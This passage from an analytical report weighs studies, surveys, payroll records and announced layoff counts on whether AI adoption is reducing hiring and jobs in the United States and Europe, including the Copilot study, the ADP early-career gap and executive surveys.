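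Other studies have not found lower total demand for workers at companies that use AI. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found no reduction in American job postings at companies or in industries that had adopted more AI. A study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found that total employment at French companies reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from employment at other companies. The French result does not support the claim that the heaviest users of AI are already shrinking.

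### What happened when companies bought Copilot

The best evidence that AI itself reduces hiring comes from programming. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studies 5,414 multinational companies that employ 38% of American programmers. All of them already stored and reviewed their code on Microsoft's GitHub platform when GitHub began selling its AI assistant, Copilot, to large organisations in January 2023. Copilot suggests lines of code and answers questions about a company's existing software.

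At a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve a tool like Copilot before employees can install it. They already meet when the GitHub contract comes up for its regular review, so a company whose review fell in early 2023 was likely to adopt Copilot sooner than one whose review fell a year later. The companies had set these schedules before Copilot existed, so the dates should be unrelated to how many programmers each was about to hire.

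A year after their review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. The review led only a minority of companies to adopt Copilot, so the effect on those companies must be several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that it cut their technical hiring by 29%, which would take a typical company from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39. The reviews made no difference in the two cases where the economists expected none, technical hiring before Copilot's launch and the hiring of accountants after it.

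The companies did not lose more of their existing staff, and their technical headcount did not measurably change within the year. The average company had 8,000 employees, so 16 fewer hires a quarter come to 0.2% of its workforce, or 0.8% if the shortfall lasted a year. Executives in Morgan Stanley's surveys said AI had led them to leave 12% to 15% of jobs unfilled. Their answers covered every kind of AI and every occupation, but programming is among the work that AI changed first, so one would expect a large effect there.

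Almost all of the decline fell on beginners who mainly write code. Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by roughly 40% at companies that adopted Copilot because of their review. Companies hired about as many experienced engineers as before but became choosier. The new hires had about 1.3 more years of potential experience, and more of them had a master's degree or doctorate.

The study also shows how easily an executive could overestimate AI's effect on hiring. At companies that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell by a third, from 2.7% of the workforce in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. An executive who had bought Copilot during those years would have seen at least as steep a fall and might have attributed all of it to the software. Companies that later adopted Copilot had also been hiring more than non-adopters before its launch, which helps explain why simpler comparisons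 often find that companies using AI grow.

Eleanor Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but a finding that the product closes off jobs for young programmers is unlikely to help sell it. A greater limitation is that the data end in June 2025, before companies widely used AI to complete whole programming tasks.

The Danish payroll study described earlier found a similar pattern. Bonin and colleagues traced the slower growth of AI adopters to reduced hiring. The number of employees with less than two years at the company fell about 24% below its earlier trend. Employment fell 25% below trend in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 7% in other occupations. Large adopters also moved jobs out of the exposed occupations, but their total headcount stayed on trend.

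Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused these declines, since a company may plan its software and staffing together. The Danish and American results differ on total employment, possibly because of company size. The American companies are large multinationals, while the Danish losses come from small companies, where hiring a few fewer people soon shows in the headcount.

### The arrival of AI agents

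Much of this evidence predates the spread of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using other software. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) measured that spread on OpenRouter, a service through which millions of users access AI models. Responses in which a model used outside software rose from 8.5% of the service's traffic in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

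Borri and colleagues then looked at how the share prices of 1,784 listed American companies moved in weeks when agent use grew unusually fast. They treated a company as more exposed to agents if its shares tended to rise in those weeks. A company one standard deviation more exposed than average posted 2.1% fewer jobs than otherwise expected over the next six months, and 3.2% fewer over nine. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable programming agent, in September 2025, the six-month gap was 4.7%. It was confined to non-senior positions.

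This measures AI use only indirectly, because investors may bid up a company's shares when they expect it to replace staff with agents, whether or not it has done so. More exposed companies were only slightly more likely to mention agents in later filings and earnings calls. The probability rose by 1.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. The results are hard to reconcile with Liu and Webber's, which also use job postings collected by the data company Lightcast. Part of the explanation may be that general AI exposure did not predict fewer postings in Borri and colleagues' data either, once they accounted for agents.

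### The 19% gap among young workers

Most research on early-career workers compares occupations instead of companies. The best-known example, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, an American company that runs other companies' payrolls. It follows a fixed set of employers, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work AI could do or speed up.

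Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. The published gap compares the two:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

so employment in the exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace. Press reports can make this sound like a 19% fall, but more than 40% of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations. Total employment in this age group fell by only 2%. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

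The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025 and has widened since. Companies hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, but departures did not rise among the young workers they already had. Employment of the youngest workers also fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, with no such pattern where people mainly use it to help with their work. Base pay hardly changed in either group of occupations, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a good deal in well-paid exposed jobs.

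The executives Morgan Stanley surveyed also reported the heaviest job losses among early-career workers. But the payroll records suggest a much smaller total loss. People aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A shortfall of 21 percentage points among those exposed workers comes to at most 1.2% of all jobs over three and a half years, or about 0.3% a year.

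### Interest rates, the hiring boom and education

The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth. Its ranges are calculated from the standard errors published by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. They have tested several other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations.

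| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Higher interest rates do not seem to explain the gap, although they are a plausible cause because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap unchanged. The gap also kept growing after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. However, the adjustment may not capture how higher rates affected software companies and other employers of office workers in 2022,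 because it relies on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods.

Others blame the end of the pandemic hiring boom. A slump in the technology industry can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out technology companies or computer occupations barely changes the results. The timing is harder to dismiss. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment of young people in the most exposed ones rose by 13 points from 2018–2019 to the middle of 2020, then fell by 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a mere return to normal would have ended in late 2022, when relative employment had returned to its starting level. The other 17 points of the fall came after that.

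On the same figures, however, the decline was no faster after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than before it. The figure fell 13 points between mid-2020 and the release, or more than 5 points a year, and 17 points between the release and June 2026, or a little under 5 a year. AI can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

Remote work could hurt beginners because they are harder to train and supervise from a distance, and many remote jobs are also exposed to AI. Research using online professional profiles and job postings found that adjusting for remote work considerably weakened the link with AI. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

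The most serious of these objections concerns education. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap, and the range then includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may harm graduates more because it is best at the sort of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of the effect they want to measure. But graduates may also have struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right, so the effect of AI could plausibly be half of the headline figure or less.

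The ADP employers may also be unusual, since they are larger than average and have more staff in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The range for the survey estimate included zero. The comparison ends before the gap's latest widening, and the household survey is less precise for narrow groups, but the difference is still a good reason not to apply the 19% figure to all young Americans.

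European studies report similar results to the American one, though the figures they give are smaller. In Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 5.5% since ChatGPT's launch, according to HR Reporter's *GenAI favours senior staff at expense of new talent*. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from the German research institute ifo, reports that employment has fallen among career starters in exposed occupations but is stable overall. In France, Bergeaud and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had dropped more in exposed occupations than in others, but so had the number of contracts that ended.

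Studies differ on whether these patterns are linked to companies' use of AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) summarises Danish research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found the same age pattern but no link with whether an employer encouraged its staff to use AI. An American study by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI, relative to other companies. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) cites other research that found no distinct fall in junior hiring since chatbots appeared. It is fairly well established in several countries that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, but how much of this is due to AI is still disputed.

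### Twelve industries

Morgan Stanley's economists analyzed industry statistics in November 2026. According to Sina, they found that American output per employee was 2.4% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, about twice the average growth rate of the past twenty years. Twelve industries with high AI exposure contributed 2.0 percentage points of this growth, up from 1.4 points a year earlier, and all other industries contributed 0.4.

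According to the article's headline, the twelve industries account for "nearly 90%" of the gain. But two points out of 2.4 is 83%, or at most 87% allowing for rounding.

The 2.0 points do not measure AI's contribution. Six months earlier, the bank's team had attributed the faster growth to investment, above all in AI infrastructure, which gives each worker more equipment. It had seen little sign of companies reorganising their work, and the November update largely keeps to this view. The job cuts in highly exposed industries also raise output per employee, but only a little. If an industry produces 8% more with 1% fewer people, output per employee rises by 9.1%, and nearly all of that rise comes from the growth in output.

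Trends also differed among industries highly exposed to AI. Software and data processing companies were cutting jobs faster while their output grew strongly, as one would expect if AI were doing some of the work. Computer manufacturers were hiring faster while their output and productivity fell.

Danish records also show job losses in industries with high AI exposure, but Bonin and colleagues calculated that AI adoption accounted for only about a quarter of the difference between more and less exposed industries. The rest arose because the exposed industries contained more shrinking companies, whether or not those companies used AI. If the same is true in the United States, most of the job losses in exposed industries would have happened anyway.

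### Finance and information

Financial activities and information, the two US sectors that have adopted AI fastest, lost a combined average of 28,000 jobs a month in early 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Tech, finance sectors in US losing 28,000 jobs monthly show AI impact* (2026), a Bloomberg report from July. Total employment grew by about 113,000 a month from January to May, so the other sectors together must have added around 141,000 a month.

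The two sectors employ roughly 12 million people, so losing 28,000 jobs a month would shrink them by nearly 3% in a year. Wave 2 of Morgan Stanley's survey, which included banks and software companies, found a 5% loss from AI alone, though it covered several countries and a narrower set of industries. The official sector figures include losses from every cause, so the survey result looks high for American companies. The July figure covers the first months of 2026 and does not measure the pace in autumn.

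Economists disagreed about the cause. AI is likely to reduce employment in finance because about a quarter of the jobs there are held by office and administrative staff, such as bank tellers and claims processors. Pooja Sriram of Barclays thought some of the losses could come from AI replacing workers, but also that many companies were cutting costs to pay for their investments in AI. Jobs cut for that second reason would be lost because of AI even though it did none of the work. Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, saw no effect of AI yet. He pointed out that layoffs in finance had not risen unusually in 2026, which would mean that any effect was coming from companies hiring more slowly and not replacing people who left.

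### What national totals could hide

American job growth had stalled by November 2026, when payrolls fell by 6,000 and unemployment was 4.0%, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, with growth at the low end of its range over the past two years.

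The productivity figure is a useful check on Morgan Stanley's executives. In Wave 1, American executives estimated that AI had made their companies 10.8% more productive in a year. Companies using AI in a business function employ about 32% of American workers. If all of them had gained as much, AI alone would have raised national productivity by

0.32 × 10.8 ≈ 3.5 points,

which is more than the whole increase from every cause. If only half of those workers were at companies with such gains, AI would still account for 1.7 points and leave very little for everything else. This adds to the earlier doubts about which companies the survey reached and what their executives meant by productivity. A contribution of up to about one point is easier to accept, since that is how far productivity growth has recently exceeded its twenty-year average.

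Employment totals are much less useful for ruling out job losses from AI. The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs, and the estimate of each month's change has a margin of error of more than 100,000. The losses that finance chiefs expected from AI in 2026 average about 42,000 jobs a month, and the shortfall of young workers in the ADP data would be of similar size if it applied to the whole country. Neither would stand out in a monthly report. Annual totals are more accurate, but nobody knows how many jobs the economy would have added without AI.

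A much larger loss would be hard to miss in official statistics. If every American company using AI in a business function had lost 4% of its jobs to it within a year, the average for Wave 1, the loss would be about 2 million jobs, or 170,000 a month. For employment to grow as it did in early 2026 despite that loss, the country would have had to add more than 280,000 jobs a month without AI. Such a boom is unlikely, because companies in industries far removed from AI have also been hiring cautiously. In any case, American executives in Wave 1 reported a net gain in jobs.

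The unemployment rate is an even less sensitive measure, because it counts only people who are out of work and looking for it. If half a million people lost their jobs to AI in one year and all kept searching, the rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points. But a 23-year-old who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop or go back to university, and then isn't counted as unemployed.

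## What companies and workers say happened

Companies that use AI report hiring fewer people far more often than dismissing anyone. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published the most detailed accounts in November in *Working with AI* (2026). Its researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and ten were hiring more, mainly to introduce the tools. Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

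Anthropic interviewed its own customers, so the sample left out companies that had tried Claude and given up. Managers also may not want to tell a supplier about redundancies, even anonymously. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the researchers chose the companies for variety, from hedge funds and law firms to trucking companies, and not to represent American business. It is hard to say which result would have suited Anthropic best. A finding of few layoffs makes AI easier to sell, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years.

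### Growing without hiring

Most of the reduced hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from positions that companies left empty after someone resigned. Morgan Stanley counted these empty positions in its surveys, but not jobs that companies never created. Suppose a company of 1,000 people planned 50 new positions to handle more orders, then found that with AI it needed none. If it also eliminated no jobs and refilled every vacancy, its net job change would be zero.

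A company can also hire less than it planned and still add jobs overall. The interviews therefore support Morgan Stanley's finding that companies leave positions empty, but they don't confirm a net loss of jobs.

In the New York Fed's August survey, 4% of AI-using service companies had laid off workers because of AI, close to the two out of 58 companies in Anthropic's sample. But only about 15% had hired fewer workers, compared with two thirds of Anthropic's sample. The New York Fed's question covered only six months, and Anthropic's customers probably use AI more intensively than an ordinary company with a few chatbot subscriptions. Executives may also mention changes in a long conversation about AI that they would forget when filling in a form.

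Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, describes several of the companies. One introduced a document-checking tool, hoping to double its human reviewers' speed and cut the next year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. It set that hiring goal before achieving the productivity gain meant to justify it. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, while others still need more than ten. Management has struggled to persuade people to take on twice the work and has considered giving them gift cards.

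Contractors were among the first to lose work. Nine companies had cut back on outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work, and one financial company had dropped more than 100 offshore data and software contractors. Contractors are usually on another company's payroll, often in another country, so the client can truthfully report that it has dismissed none of its own employees. Cuts to offshore contractors don't appear in American payroll records either.

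Six start-ups estimated how many people they would need without AI, and their answers averaged four times their current staff. At that rate, a start-up of 20 people would need 80 without AI, or 60 more jobs. But a founder who had to pay 80 people might never have raised enough money to start, so it is doubtful that all 60 jobs would have existed.

Five of the 58 companies had dismissed employees who firmly resisted using AI, and two had dismissed people because of automation. Dismissals for resisting AI are in a sense due to AI, but the jobs may still exist and go to someone else.

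The interviews also give a reason to doubt executives' estimates of productivity. One executive discovered that employees were hiding that AI saved them ten hours a week, which they wanted to spend walking their dogs. Someone who finishes 40 hours of work in 30 is a third more productive per hour, but the employer sees the same output for the same pay. Executives may miss some gains in this way, although the surveys discussed earlier suggest that they more often overestimate them. Among the uses of AI for which interviewees described a benefit, 55% increased the company's output, 19% reduced its costs, and only 1% gave employees more time off. Employees who hide their free time would presumably not have mentioned it.

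### Snowflake, Shopify and Anthropic itself

Morgan Stanley heard similar accounts at its technology conference in San Francisco in March 2026. Lichtenberg reports that most discussions of office work there were about raising productivity and growing without extra staff, although some companies had reduced headcount. Snowflake, which sells cloud software for storing and analysing data, had cut about 200 positions in the fourth quarter and linked the cuts to AI. It still added a net 37 workers, and its revenue grew by 30%. Apart from those cuts, hiring must have exceeded departures by about 237 people.

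Shopify, which makes software for online shops, had reduced its headcount for eight to ten quarters in a row. This is a clearer case of a company shrinking, but the decline must have begun between the middle of 2023 and early 2024, long before companies used AI agents widely. AI may well have helped Shopify manage with fewer people later, but it is less likely to have started the decline.

Anthropic, probably among the companies furthest along in adopting AI, has studied its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents working interactively with employees worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of the technical workforce fell from 21% to 14%.

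Over the past year, however, Anthropic had tripled in size. If its technical workforce tripled too, the number of junior technical jobs would have doubled, even though their share fell from 21% to 14%. Even at Anthropic, only about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said in an internal survey in April that they had reduced hiring because of AI.

Anthropic's growth comes largely from selling AI, which an insurer or a carmaker can't copy. The company also had a reason to describe itself as unusually efficient. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing because Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon. Still, Anthropic is an exception to the September claim that the companies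 furthest along in adopting AI were already cutting jobs.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs, another investment bank, counts the layoffs that companies publicly attribute to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a total of 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The total equals 0.13% of American payroll jobs.

The count includes a job only if the company announced a layoff and named AI as the reason. It leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, the changes Anthropic's customers mostly described. As of June, Goldman estimated from its own model that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, more than twice the average number of announced layoffs.

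Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, keeps a separate count of announced job cuts in the United States. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) gives Challenger's total for cuts attributed to AI as 214,218 from 2023 through November 2026. Without November, the total is about 193,000, fairly close to Goldman's. This similarity suggests that the two firms interpret company announcements in much the same way, but both rely on what companies say caused the cuts.

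The monthly figures are extremely uneven. The table combines Lichtenberg's and CFi.CN's figures with the October total in Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

| Month in 2026 | Announced cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | about 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

A monthly count of announced AI job cuts is a poor measure of how many people lost their jobs to AI that month. The count's 97% fall between May and October can't mean that companies reduced their use of AI by that much. A few large employers can dominate a month's announcements, and an announcement may cover cuts that a company plans to make over several years. Procter & Gamble, for example, recently said it would use automation to reduce its supply-chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030.

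The annual figures are steadier but hard to interpret. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that total announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 were 41% lower than a year earlier. Over the same period, cuts blamed on AI rose by 160% to 142,393, or 21% of the total. By these figures, AI's share a year earlier was only about 5%, and cuts for all other reasons have roughly halved since. AI may have eliminated more jobs while other cuts fell, or some companies may now blame AI for cuts that they would previously have attributed to restructuring or costs.

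Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said the mix of companies citing AI had changed. In November, consumer goods makers and insurers cited it as well as technology companies, and they linked it to long-term plans for how they would work. This makes it less likely that the trend is just a fashion among software companies.

AI also creates jobs that would not appear in layoff counts or surveys of AI adopters. Goldman estimates that employment in data-centre construction is 319,000 higher than the normal trend since 2022 would imply. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this estimate of extra jobs would be misleading, because the layoff figure counts announcements and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished. Dismissed customer-service workers also can't simply become electricians. At Morgan Stanley's conference, the cloud computing company CoreWeave said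 that data-centre construction was short of thousands of skilled tradespeople and that their skills took years to learn.

### Reasons to exaggerate or hide AI's role

A company can make a layoff look like progress by blaming it on AI, whereas blaming weak sales or having hired too many people in 2021 means admitting to a problem. Investors may reward the AI explanation, and outsiders can't easily disprove it.

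Some companies may also be cutting staff to pay for AI, as the Barclays economist Pooja Sriram suspected was happening in finance. Andy Challenger argued in April that companies were moving the money for the jobs they cut to AI, even where AI was not replacing those jobs.

The timing of layoffs also makes it harder to tell whether AI caused them. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for economic downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). For instance, a company may buy invoice-processing software but keep its invoicing team while business is good, then close the team when a recession comes two years later. The software made the team unnecessary, but the recession determined when its members lost their jobs. An announcement that gives only one of these reasons will be incomplete, and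 a count taken before the recession will miss the job losses.

Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, warns against blaming the recent layoffs only on automation, partly because the workplace analytics company ActivTrak found that AI users worked 90 minutes a day longer than other employees. This is weak evidence, because people with too much to do have more reason to try AI. Challenger and the data company Lightcast advise checking whether a company can name the work that AI has changed, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). This is a better test, because someone can verify a specific claim like "Software now answers 60% of our customers' calls" but not a vague one like "AI is transforming our business."

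Other companies have reasons to keep quiet. To automate a job, an employer usually needs help from the people who do it, since they know which exceptions matter and can judge whether the AI's answers are right. One of Anthropic's interviewees compared helping with such a project to building their own coffin. A manager who needs that help has good reason not to announce that AI will eliminate jobs. Leaving vacancies unfilled attracts less attention and, as Neely points out, requires no announcement or consultation.

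Since March 2025, New York State has required companies filing notice of a mass layoff to say whether technology played a role. By the spring of 2026, none of the 160 companies that had filed, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked the box to say it did. Some may have concealed AI's role because an official form seemed riskier than a remark to investors. Others may have exaggerated AI's role to investors, or decided that it was too indirect to report. It isn't clear from the forms which of these happened, but they show that a company can give the state a very different account of AI's role from the one it gives investors.

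### Management optimism and employees' mood

The business researcher Mark Ma and colleagues studied what happens around such announcements, using millions of employee reviews from the website Glassdoor, thousands of financial reports, and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed American companies over five years. Ma describes the results in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026).

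As companies announced more AI investments, they also announced more job cuts attributed to AI. Ma thinks this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Managers who have spent a lot on AI are under pressure to show a return, and cutting payroll is a quick way to do that. Some companies laid people off before investing, to free up money for AI.

This account is plausible, but the correlation alone can't establish it, because almost everything connected with AI has become more frequent over the past five years. The study also relies on companies' own statements that a layoff was due to AI. A company that has just announced a large AI investment has a convenient explanation for its next round of cuts, whatever the real reason, so the same pattern would appear if companies were exaggerating AI's role.

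The average change in share price after the layoff announcements was close to zero, and more than half of the announcements had a negative effect or almost none, though some companies' shares jumped, such as those of the payments company Block. Fletcher, by contrast, said that European companies cutting the most staff had outperformed those hiring more actively. Both findings can be right, because Ma measured the reaction to an announcement, and investors may already have expected the cuts by then.

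The findings on optimism are the most relevant to Morgan Stanley's surveys. Managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link with their company's productivity, which Ma's team calculated from financial reports. Employees' views had a strong link, with companies whose staff wrote more favourably about AI tending to be more productive. If optimistic managers run companies that are no more productive than others, the gains of around 10% that AlphaWise's respondents reported deserve some suspicion. However, nearly every manager of a listed company now speaks well of AI in public, so the study might have found no link because managers' optimism varies too little to predict much.

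Ma concludes that layoffs defeat their own purpose because employees who fear for their jobs become hostile to AI and use it less effectively, which cancels some of the expected gain. The reluctant reviewers and hidden dog walks in Anthropic's interviews fit this argument. But the cause could also run the other way, since a successful company can afford good tools and secure jobs, which probably make its employees happier about AI. Comparing similar teams before and after a layoff elsewhere in the same company would help distinguish between these explanations.

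### What workers report

Workers report fewer job losses from AI than gains. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist, commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed American adults between 30 July and 4 August 2026, and presents the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). Three of the 25 questions asked about changes since 2023:

| Since 2023, has the worker ... | Yes | No |
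|---|---|---|
| lost a job due to AI, for example because AI automated its tasks? | 3% | 95% |
| landed a job that did not exist before AI, such as AI compliance specialist? | 6% | 90% |
| received a promotion or advancement they believe was related to AI? | 9% | 88% |

The remaining 3% to 4%, roughly, weren't sure. For the first question, that is about as many as answered yes. Workers can find it as hard as executives do to tell why a job disappeared. An employer that closes a department rarely explains how much of the decision was due to software.

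Three per cent of 1,250 is about 38 people. In a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, but YouGov's respondents volunteered for its panel, which adds an error of unknown size. Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to careless answers. If one respondent in a hundred ticked "yes" by mistake, about a third of the reported job losses would be false.

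The 6% is even harder to take literally. Applied to the whole country, it would mean that nearly 10 million Americans had moved into kinds of work that AI created, but Morgan Stanley's economists thought these occupations were still too few to support firm conclusions. Many respondents were probably describing an existing job that had gained some AI tasks. C.H. Robinson, a logistics company, said at Morgan Stanley's conference that its employees would in future manage procedures and context for AI agents instead of running operations directly. A freight planner in that position might reasonably say the job didn't exist before AI, even if the job title hadn't changed.

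Dixon's sample included only people with jobs, so it left out anyone who had lost a job to AI in June and was still looking for work in August, as well as anyone who had retired early or gone back to university. Leaving these people out matters more if displaced workers stay out of work for a long time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers are taking about five weeks longer to find a job and that workers aged 35 and over are the worst affected.

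The unemployment rate, which was 4.1% in July, limits how large the omission can be. If a quarter of the unemployed had lost their jobs to AI, adding them would raise the 3% to about 4% of everyone working or looking for work. Even if AI had caused all unemployment, the total would be only 7%. People who have stopped looking for work would add to these totals. Young people who never found a first job are a bigger omission for the debate about AI. The question covers only job losses, so it misses them, although the payroll records suggest that weaker hiring has affected them most.

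The promotions may partly reflect training, but Dixon's three questions don't show who received any. Coursera, which sells online courses, told Morgan Stanley's conference that its AI courses had 15 enrolments a minute in 2025, up from 8 in 2024. That is almost 8 million enrolments in a year, but one person can enrol in several courses and finish none of them. The buyers are increasingly companies, so managers often decide who gets a place. If they choose the people they already intend to promote, training will do little for those whose jobs are at risk.

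Some of the most useful training happens on the job. At a law firm in Anthropic's interviews, AI now writes first drafts of some documents that junior lawyers used to write. The juniors review these drafts with senior lawyers so that they still learn to recognise a good one. Another company decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query the company's data themselves. It saves the salaries but loses the people who would have become its experienced analysts.

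### From 11% of jobs to 3% of workers

Executives in Wave 1 said AI had led their companies to eliminate 11% of jobs in one year, while 3% of Dixon's workers had lost a job to it in about three and a half years. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things in different populations.

If AI had eliminated 11% of all American jobs, 110 positions would be gone for every 1,000 workers. That number falls to 18 if we count only companies like those AlphaWise surveyed and use the same assumptions as in the earlier dilution example. Some of the eliminated positions were probably empty already, for instance because a company gave up looking for a replacement and then removed the post. Other people moved to new work with the same employer. Some of those who lost their jobs were still unemployed when YouGov ran its survey.

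| Step | Positions or people left, per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|
| 11% of all jobs eliminated | 110 |
| Only at companies using AI in a business function (32%) | 35 |
| Only at companies like those in Wave 1 (assumed half) | 18 |
| Someone held the position (assumed three quarters) | 13 |
| The holder had to leave the company (assumed half) | 7 |
| The holder had found another job by the time of the survey (assumed four fifths) | 5 |

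On these assumptions, a survey of employed people would find that about 5 in 1,000 had lost a job to AI in one year. Dixon's 3% is 30 in 1,000 since the start of 2023, or about 8 in 1,000 a year. The workers' figure is therefore slightly higher than expected from the executives' figure.

Jobs that companies did not backfill, another 12% in Wave 1, are not counted in the workers' total. The previous holder resigned or retired and would answer no to Dixon's question, and the person who might have been hired doesn't know the job would have existed. The net job loss that Morgan Stanley found came from these positions, so a survey of workers' own job losses can't confirm or refute it.

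The last three assumptions in the table are guesses, and changing them affects the result a lot. If nine in ten holders had to leave their company, the expected number would rise from 5 to almost 10. It would fall if we used the American executives' figures, since they reported that 17% of jobs had been eliminated or left unfilled, compared with 23% for all five countries. Dixon's survey is therefore compatible with the 11%, but also with a figure half as large. A better test would be to ask people who had left AI-using companies, including those now out of work, why they left and whether anyone had replaced them.
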